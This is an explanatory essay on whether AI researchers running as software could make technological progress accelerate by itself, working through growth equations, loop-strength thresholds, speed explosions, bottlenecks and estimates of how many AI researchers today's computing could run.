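# Do digital minds add new feedback loops to technological progress? Faster hardware, better design and their limits

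## What is claimed beyond ordinary technological acceleration?

Technology has a feedback loop wherever the product of one round of work becomes a tool for the next. Better steel makes better machine tools, which in turn make better steel. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably take part in such loops. But the people in these loops have changed far less than their tools. Chip designers today, for example, have vastly better instruments than those in 1976, but their brains are much the same.

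Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have asked what would happen if researchers were themselves a product of technology, as programs running on computer hardware (a digital substrate) the way human minds run on brains. Faster chips would then speed up the researchers or multiply them, and better design would make them more capable. Progress might run faster as a result. A much bolder claim is that progress would keep accelerating by itself, with years of advances packed into months. An argument for faster progress does not establish this bolder claim, and Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers on the subject often conflate the two.

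### Technology already feeds on itself

Computers already help design new computers. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, wrote on Edge, a science writing website, that engineers built the first computers with pencil, paper, screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, he added, designers set some high-level parameters and computers filled in twelve levels of intermediate design.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) proposes a general law that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable methods for the next, so the overall pace rises exponentially. In Kurzweil's account, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve until its gains run out, and then another method takes over. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and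 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil extended the trend to technology as a whole and expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

The essay contains a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. To get the steeper curve in the data, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially of its own accord, and lets knowledge accumulate in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially too, which makes the curve a double exponential. (The closed formula in the essay actually simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which is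 slower, but the equations do yield the double exponential.)

In this model, each new piece of knowledge is no harder to find than the last. The acceleration comes entirely from outside money entering the loop, not from engineers who think better.

The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to population size, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. There was a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and more ideas supported more people. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, compared this loop in 2021 with a new one, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

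The substitution matters partly because a human researcher needs two decades or more of growing up and schooling. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if AI did all the work of AI research, efficiency gains at their present pace would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. They think AI may differ from long-standing feedback loops, such as better chips powering better chip-design tools, in how large a share of the work on the next generation it would do.

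### What changes when the researcher is a program

Programs differ from people in speed, in how they multiply and in how far their makers can alter them.

Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and more research funding won't change that. A program's speed, however, depends on the machine it runs on, so if somebody builds a program that thinks at human speed, the next generation of chips will run it faster.

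The first program able to do research may take decades of work to create, but a copy costs only the hardware to run it. Copying could therefore add many human-level minds, whereas one more among eight billion would hardly matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

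Copying also spreads whatever one copy learns. Kurzweil describes how a team spent years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, after which any other computer could load the trained patterns in seconds. If one of a million identical workers takes a course, all of them can then have the skill, so the course is about a million times as valuable as it would be to a single person. Similarly, a version that does 10 percent more work per unit of computing can replace its predecessor on every machine.

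Digital minds could also be edited. Developers can change one parameter in a program, run the altered version beside the original and keep whichever does better. Kurzweil wrote of minds whose intelligence is "no longer of fixed capacity". Nobody can alter a scientist's brain that precisely and repeatably to see whether the science improves, but cruder interventions hint at some room for gains. For example, magnetic stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex can improve working memory.

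*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that an explosion in either could happen without the other. Brain emulation, in which a program reproduces the workings of a particular brain, illustrates the difference. Faster hardware would speed up an emulation, and more hardware would allow more copies of it. But beyond a certain point, Chalmers notes, emulating brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent, so someone would have to change the design to achieve that.

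### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

I. J. Good, a British statistician, made the classic statement of the bold claim in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could build others better than itself, that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument concerns better design and does not depend on raw speed. Good also guessed that computers' pulse rate would reach perhaps a million times the brain's, according to *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web collection on organism.earth. Even so, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a great many things in parallel.

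Good's argument does not justify "unquestionably", because it leaves open how much better each machine is and how much that improvement helps with designing the next. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: whenever designers become more intelligent, their skill at designing intelligent systems grows in proportion. This could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good's reasoning requires, but the gains compound to only about 21 percent above the starting point.

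Chalmers still takes the argument seriously, and replies that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, over enough generations to get far beyond human ability. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not rescue it. Writers who fear an explosion see much the same crux. The summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posted as *New report*, asks what returns an investment in cognition brings, whether a mind can reinvest them in becoming smarter, and whether the process then dies out or explodes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a feedback structure does not by itself supply a growth law.

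### The research equation

A growth law needs an equation, and most recent work starts from one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency: how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of AI capability. It doubles when the computing power needed halves. For the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or between nine and ten doublings.
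- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- R is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems and computers.
- δ is a constant for productivity, the progress that a unit of effort brings when everything else stays the same.
- λ, which is at most 1, captures duplication. Twice as many researchers working at once discover less than twice as much, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort raises the output by 41 percent.
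- β, which is above 0, captures the growing difficulty of ideas. Researchers pick the easy improvements first. With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort can produce.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g_A:

g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort stays constant, the last factor shrinks as A rises, and growth slows. Steady progress therefore requires increasing effort. Economic studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, find this pattern.

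AI enters this account of ordinary research through R. Suppose people do the research and AI multiplies their work, so that R = L · A^s, where L is human labour. The exponent s is an elasticity, which means that when A rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by s percent. For an ordinary tool, s is small. If a design program becomes twice as good and its users do 7 percent more research as a result, s is 0.1.

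At the other extreme, AI does all the work. The computing power that runs the AI researchers replaces human labour in the equation, and s equals 1, because halving the computing that each AI researcher needs doubles the number that can run on the same chips. Ord points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour, not the explosion of intelligence that Good had in mind, since the researchers need less computing but don't become more intelligent. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

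### How strong must the loop be?

Write g_L for the growth rate of human labour and g_R for that of research effort. Since R = L · A^s, effort grows at g_R = g_L + s · g_A. In the growth equation above, more effort pushes g_A up at the rate λ · g_R, while harder ideas pull it down at the rate β · g_A. Growth is steady when the push and the pull cancel:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = (λ/β) · (g_L + s · g_A)

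Moving the terms with g_A to one side gives:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_L / (1 − k), where k = sλ/β

The quantity k is the loop strength. A 1 percent gain in A raises research effort by s percent, which eventually raises A by a further sλ/β percent, or k percent. That second gain produces another of k² percent, then k³, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the series 1 + k + k² + … adds up to 1/(1 − k), the factor in the formula. Chalmers's gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent correspond to a loop strength of 0.5.

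In a field with λ/β equal to 1 and a workforce that grows by 4 percent a year, A also grows by 4 percent a year when k is 0, meaning AI contributes nothing to research. Growth rises to 8 percent when k is 0.5 and to 20 percent when k is 0.8. These are large effects, but the growth rate settles at its new level. If the workforce stopped growing, progress would slow down again, because each round of the loop returns less than went into it.

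The amplification also takes time to build up. In the example with k at 0.8 (and λ and β both at 1), a field that starts at 4 percent growth needs about 35 years to reach 10 percent, halfway to its final rate. The adjustment time depends on how fast the outside inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and computing power at leading AI companies roughly triple each year. At that pace, the same adjustment would take about fifteen months. An observer who saw growth speed up during this period could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

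When k exceeds 1, the formula gives a negative number, which means only that no steady growth rate exists. The reason is clear with a fixed workforce, where research effort changes only through A and the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power β(k − 1). If k is below 1, the exponent is negative, so every advance makes the next percentage gain slower. The exponent turns positive when k is above 1. Ideas still get harder to find, but each improvement adds more research effort than the extra difficulty requires, so the growth rate rises with no new people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

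Kurzweil's model is exactly on the boundary between the two cases, because it sets λ, β and s in the research equation to 1, which makes k equal to 1. Growth is exponential at a constant rate when spending is fixed, and the growth rate rises if spending does.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold more generally. They draw the inputs and outputs of AI research as a network, multiply the elasticities along each path by which A affects its own rate of improvement, and add up the results. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. In the simple case, past discoveries affect new ones along two paths, directly with an elasticity of 1 − β and through better AI with an elasticity of sλ. The total, 1 − β + sλ, exceeds 1 exactly when k exceeds 1.

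Full automation does not guarantee this. It sets s to 1, so k equals λ/β, the returns to research effort, usually written r. If r is below 1, progress in a fully automated laboratory would still fade unless its supply of chips kept growing. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r above 1 for three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty, while Cunningham and colleagues judge that today's loop is still below the threshold.

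The value of k can change over time. It rises as AI takes over more of the research, and it falls if an input that AI cannot supply becomes the bottleneck. A loop could therefore cross the threshold, produce a spurt of self-sustaining acceleration and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think such a spurt would be notable even if it did not last.

### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

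Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit before a finite date, when the modeled quantity becomes infinite.

| Kind of growth | Years taken by successive doublings | Where it leads |
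|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Progress continues, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| Exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | The same percentage gain every year |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Faster than any exponential, but finite at every date |
| Singular | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Infinity after two years |

The two lowest rows look alike for the first few doublings, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2. The first sequence gives a double exponential, the curve that Kurzweil saw in the history of computing.

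The research equation with constant elasticities and fixed outside inputs cannot produce that middle case. If k exceeds 1 even slightly, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, and growth is singular. With β at 1 and k at 1.1, the model reaches infinity after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling. Ord shows that this sharp jump comes from the form of the equation. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to A times the logarithm of A, for example, growth is super-exponential without a singularity. The equation also treats feedback as instantaneous, although every real round of improvement takes time. Ord proves that if this time cannot shrink towards zero, growth cannot be singular.

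Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the word "singularity", found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world", and wrote that growth rates would be extraordinarily large but still finite. A singular model can still be useful over a limited range, just as an exponential describes a population's early growth, before crowding slows it. To be useful, it would have to fit the growth better than an exponential does until some limit takes over.

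"Intelligence explosion" doesn't fit in a single place in the table because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This second sense is looser and more common, and it doesn't require the explosion to be self-sustaining. A loop with a strength of 0.95 would eventually multiply growth by twenty, enough to fit a year of progress into less than three weeks, but it would still depend on a steady increase in people or chips from outside. A loop with a strength slightly above 1 could accelerate by itself but take decades to produce such a dramatic speedup.

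## What does faster hardware add when the researchers run on it?

Faster chips alone could produce singular growth, even if the minds running on them became no smarter. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems equally good at chip design then take over. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then move onto the new chips, think twice as fast and finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, computers would become infinitely fast four years after the AI systems started.

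Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". Subjective years are years as the researchers experience them, so each doubling takes as much thinking as the last but less calendar time.

The assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking is generous. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much thinking as the one before, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each took twice as much, faster thinking would only just offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling would take two years, as it did for the humans. Ord points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, has required growing amounts of labour and capital.

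Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a mailing-list post, objected that computer power does not equal smartness. That is true, but a faster mind can get through more work in a year even if it is no smarter. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible forecast, since nothing justified extending the doublings forever. The scenario also ignored gains in intelligence. Chalmers includes them. If each generation is twice as fast and also 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both could still increase greatly.

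### Solomonoff counted scientists

Chalmers and Ord trace the speed argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. However, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a growing number of AI scientists, not faster ones. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With M for the yearly spending on AI scientists and a for a constant, the model is:

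dc/dt = M · x

d(ln x)/dt = a · c

The first equation adds to the community whatever the year's budget can buy. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose a so that the original community halves the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, c is 2 and the halving time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives:

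dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + M

Because c appears squared, it reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years if one year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

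Solomonoff also estimated the model's costs in dollars. Hardware equal to a human brain might have cost $10 million in 1985, so matching the ten thousand brains of the computer science community would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

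In terms of the research equation, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0, so twice as many scientists make exactly twice the progress and improvements never get harder to find. The model leaves out how fast each scientist thinks. An afterthought to the article considers machines that are better because they are larger. Solomonoff preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room, because human scientists communicate mostly through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. A machine n times as large might therefore be far more than n times as productive.

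### How much faster must each generation be?

The four-year sum assumes that every generation of machines is twice as fast as the last. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity requires much less. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) uses a model much like Kurzweil's, in which the world's knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to computing power, V. If V rises exponentially with W, a singularity follows. Moravec thought that relationship too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. If V is proportional to W, as Kurzweil assumed, growth is only exponential, but if V is proportional to W², there is still a singularity.

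Moravec tried the square because knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the number of computers. Either effect alone would give exponential growth in this model, but together they give a singularity.

Ord restates the threshold in generations of machines. Suppose the first generation needs two years to design the second. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, its own round takes 2/n years, and the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. (That is less than four years because the second generation is already four times as fast as the first, instead of twice.)

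| Speed of the nth generation (first = 1) | Years for 10 rounds | Years for 1,000 rounds | Years for a million rounds | Years for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 5.9 | 15.0 | 28.8 | No limit |
| n^1.1 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 21.2 |
| n² | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2^(n−1), doubling each time | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any exponent above 1 is enough for a singularity, though it moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1. The exact threshold has little practical meaning. Over the first ten rounds, the top two rows of the table differ by only half a year, although only one leads to infinity. Even in the top row, the millionth round would take about a minute, and real rounds of chip design and production would stop getting shorter long before that.

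### Using fast chips and running on them

Chip engineers already use the computers that their chips make possible, but this may have done little to drive the speed loop. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers work on computers from 1998, or on computers from 2018 delivered in sealed boxes. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling might take nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen, because computing speed was not what held the engineers back.

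A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed. Engineers find the slowest paths in a chip by simulating its physics, and computing power usually limits how good the simulations are. Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But developing a new manufacturing process also takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would not speed up. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't known how much the work depended on simulation.

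Both figures are guesses, but Jed had seen the work. He also reported that design cycles had stayed about the same length over the years because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Faster computers had helped the engineers keep up with that complexity but had not shortened the cycles.

In the same post, Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers themselves run as software on the chips they make. Let y be the time the engineers have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with y, and y advances in proportion to chip speed, then:

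dy/dt = e^y

The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at the finite time C. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster in calendar time, whereas giving the same chips to human engineers might have saved a month. Stalls in chip technology would also be shorter in calendar time. At 64 times human speed, a stall that felt like ten years to the engineers would last about eight weeks.

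The 64-fold gain also assumes that the customers, investors, robots and sensors all speed up along with the engineers, an assumption Yudkowsky stated and called unrealistic. If they don't speed up, the engineers will spend much of their extra time waiting.

### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

Better hardware can make each mind faster or run more minds at once, and research does not benefit equally from the two. Ten times as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so in the research equation they multiply output by only 10^λ, which is about 5 if λ is 0.7 and 3.2 if λ is 0.5. Researchers who think ten times as fast can still read a colleague's result before starting the next project, so their speed doesn't add duplication. If everything they depend on also becomes ten times as fast, they do a year's work in a tenth of a year, and output per calendar year rises tenfold.

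Better chips can add researchers or speed up the whole research operation, and the difference affects whether the loop can sustain itself. Let A in the research equation stand for chip performance, with everything else held fixed. The loop strength is λ/β if better chips add researchers, as with full automation, and 1/β if they speed up the whole operation. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, for example, adding researchers gives a strength of 0.63, so the loop fades, while speeding up the operation gives 1.25, so the loop accelerates by itself.

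The value of λ is uncertain. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40, although λ is normally assumed to be at most 1 in the research equation. Taken literally, a value of 1.40 would mean that ten times as many researchers produce 25 times as much. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may overstate the returns to research effort, because computing power was also growing rapidly over the same years.

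Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that extra time is worth much more to science than extra people. Inventors could not have developed the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel, similarly, has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, which suggests that its most valuable discoveries have to wait for current ones. Computers are very good at such long sequences. By Yudkowsky's estimate, people talking non-stop for 150,000 years could have exchanged about 10^12 remarks one after another, while a processor from 2013 could carry out 10^14 operations in sequence in a day. (A remark does contain a lot more thought than a multiplication.)

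Yudkowsky's main example of how badly performance can scale with the number of people was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than fifty thousand, who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. The example also applies less to AI systems, which could copy a skill from the best player to all the others.

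However, progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, as one participant pointed out in an online debate about the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's predictions (collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*). So acceleration doesn't require faster thinking, as Kremer's loop between people and ideas already suggested.

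### What a fast mind waits for

How much faster hardware speeds up research depends on how much of the work is thinking. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a laboratory closes overnight so its researchers can sleep, its progress must be limited more by their brains than by its instruments. In astronomy and particle physics, where researchers schedule every minute of the apparatus, doubling the scientists' speed would do little to speed up the research. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme because it hardly needs instruments.

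Laboratories that close overnight have limited spare capacity. An instrument that runs eight hours a day can do at most three times as much work by running around the clock, so researchers ten times as fast would need more instruments or better ones. Yudkowsky expected investment to shift towards instruments, but noted that they take much longer to build than an algorithm takes to rewrite.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, to this problem. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

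total speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a mind thinks ten times as fast, but 10 percent of its original working time was spent waiting for things that don't speed up. The total speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3. Ten ordinary copies would give the same speedup if λ were about 0.72. Thinking a hundred times as fast gives a speedup of 9.2, and the speedup can't exceed 10 however fast the mind thinks. The limit is much lower when thinking makes up less of the work. In Duraisamy's example, making 40 percent of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65 percent.

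The same 10 percent would stop the speed explosion from reaching infinity. In a two-year round it comes to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, so the rounds would last 2, 1.1, 0.65 years and so on, but never less than those ten weeks. Computers would still end up doubling in speed about ten times as often as before.

Amdahl's law treats waiting time as fixed, which Duraisamy admits is simplistic. Fast researchers would look for ways to reduce the waiting, for example by replacing experiments with simulations. Fields also differ in how much waiting they involve. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A single speedup figure for "science" would therefore hide large differences between fields.

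### How many researchers could run today?

Recent hardware has increased the number of minds that can run more than it has increased their speed. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004, and he no longer expected hardware speed to be a major continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. Chips with more parallel processors can still speed up a single mind if parts of its program can run at the same time. Otherwise, the extra processors can be used to run more copies. More efficient programs also allow more copies to run, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes as "population growth for AI labor".

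Chan and colleagues base their figure of at least millions of AI researchers on the amount of text that AI systems generate. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

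10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The estimate is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for the number of tokens per working day to be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes running costs similar to today's.

Their method follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million in October 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do. A blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world. It assumes each worker uses 57.6 million tokens in a month of 160 working hours, or 2.9 million per eight-hour day, nearly six times Chan and colleagues' middle figure. The estimates depend heavily on how much text counts as a day's work.

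None of these figures shows how fast each AI researcher would be. The blog post's budget implies 100 tokens a second, but that is an assumption. At that rate, if it never had to wait for an experiment, one copy would write 500,000 tokens, the equivalent of a person's day's work, in 83 minutes, nearly six times as fast as the person. Working day and night, each copy could do the work of 17 people, so the 20 million researchers would be about 1.2 million copies. At 10 tokens a second, the same computing power would run 12 million copies. Both workforces would produce the same amount of text, but the faster copies could finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time.

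People already use AI systems as several workers at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile of usage within the company regularly ran its coding agent Codex for more than 60 hours in a single day, the equivalent of more than 2.5 agents running around the clock.

### Can research absorb millions of workers?

Even with λ well below 1, the research equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if the workforce is large enough. At a λ of 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast, and another factor of ten thousand does the same again. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number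 of today's engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the growth model, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and recombine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then either the effort available or the effort this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller.

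Suppose AI does all the research and the standard model predicts an explosion. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion happens as predicted.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology under development, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

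This weakens the argument from past returns to research effort. If r is below 1, Trammell's model has no explosion with fixed inputs either. But an r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion, because the data come from human-sized workforces. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

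Trammell sees two obstacles to using ever more workers in AI research. The first is that experiments contain long chains of computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra copies of the researchers don't shorten these chains, and more chips only allow more experiments at once. Shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

The second obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers each need a different useful task, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell expects a large, perhaps one-time, jump in how many can work together, because copies of one program can share what they learn. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

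Nobody knows yet how tight these limits are. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools change that point. Until someone runs this experiment, the 20 million researchers are best treated as a supply of labour, and we don't know how much they would speed up research.

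### Who would notice a speed explosion?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of minds living as software in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change within their world. If they looked out at the physical world, they would see people moving more and more slowly, though not becoming any less intelligent. Even if computing speed went to infinity at a finite date, the inhabitants would experience an endless, ordinary future, and the outside world would seem to them to stop.

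People outside would see the virtual world speed up. For a while they could record events there and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow to measure anything but coarse statistical properties. Hutter doubted that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. A speed explosion could therefore happen without anyone, inside or outside, observing an intelligence explosion.

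This doesn't refute the four-year argument, which concerns calendar time. A society that noticed nothing unusual could still give the outside world a century of inventions in a year. Hutter argued that its members would be no better at thinking than before. The same holds if the extra computing power adds inhabitants instead of speeding them up. Such a society might produce more inventions per year, and one could perhaps regard it as a single, more intelligent organism. But Hutter saw no clear link between how many minds are involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

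By contrast, a mind can notice an uneven speedup. If only its surroundings speed up, it receives more information for each action it takes but has less time to think about it. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions up to a point, but new information arrives more slowly by its own clock. Sped-up AI researchers would be in this second position if they depended on laboratories and factories running at ordinary speed.

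## What does improving the design of the mind add?

A faster chip lets a mind do the same thinking in less time, while a better design gets more thinking out of each calculation or lets the mind understand things it couldn't before. If the mind does AI research, a better design may help it find the next improvement sooner, or find one it would otherwise have missed.

This loop could run quickly because it needs no new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether it could cause an intelligence explosion even if the stock of chips never grew. People have never had a loop like this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that humans became more capable in recent history mainly through culture and the division of labour, because their genes, unlike a program's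 code, change slowly.

### Cheaper to run, cheaper to train, or newly capable

A design that needs less computing to run lets the same hardware run more digital researchers as soon as the new version replaces the old one. The savings can be large. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the computing needed to run leading image-recognition systems at constant accuracy fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level between 2012 and 2017.

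Such savings matter most if the first AI systems to match human experts need much longer to think. Forethought imagines systems that take thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts until running costs fell.

A design that takes less computing to train helps at the next training run, when the developer can train an equally good model with fewer chips or a more capable model with the same chips. It doesn't help the researchers already at work. "Effective compute" is the actual computing power multiplied by the efficiency gain. More computing can also bring new abilities. GPT-3 was basically a larger version of GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, but it could write working code and translate between languages.

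Other changes add abilities more directly. For example, training on human feedback turned programs that imitated internet text into useful assistants. Forethought considers new abilities much more important than pure efficiency gains, though harder to measure. To compare the two, it counts a new ability as a doubling if it raises the systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would.

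That conversion works only if a larger number of the old researchers could have done the same work. Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that they always could. In one of his imagined exchanges, a speaker argues that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Some people can't understand it either. With unlimited time and paper, they could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra themselves.

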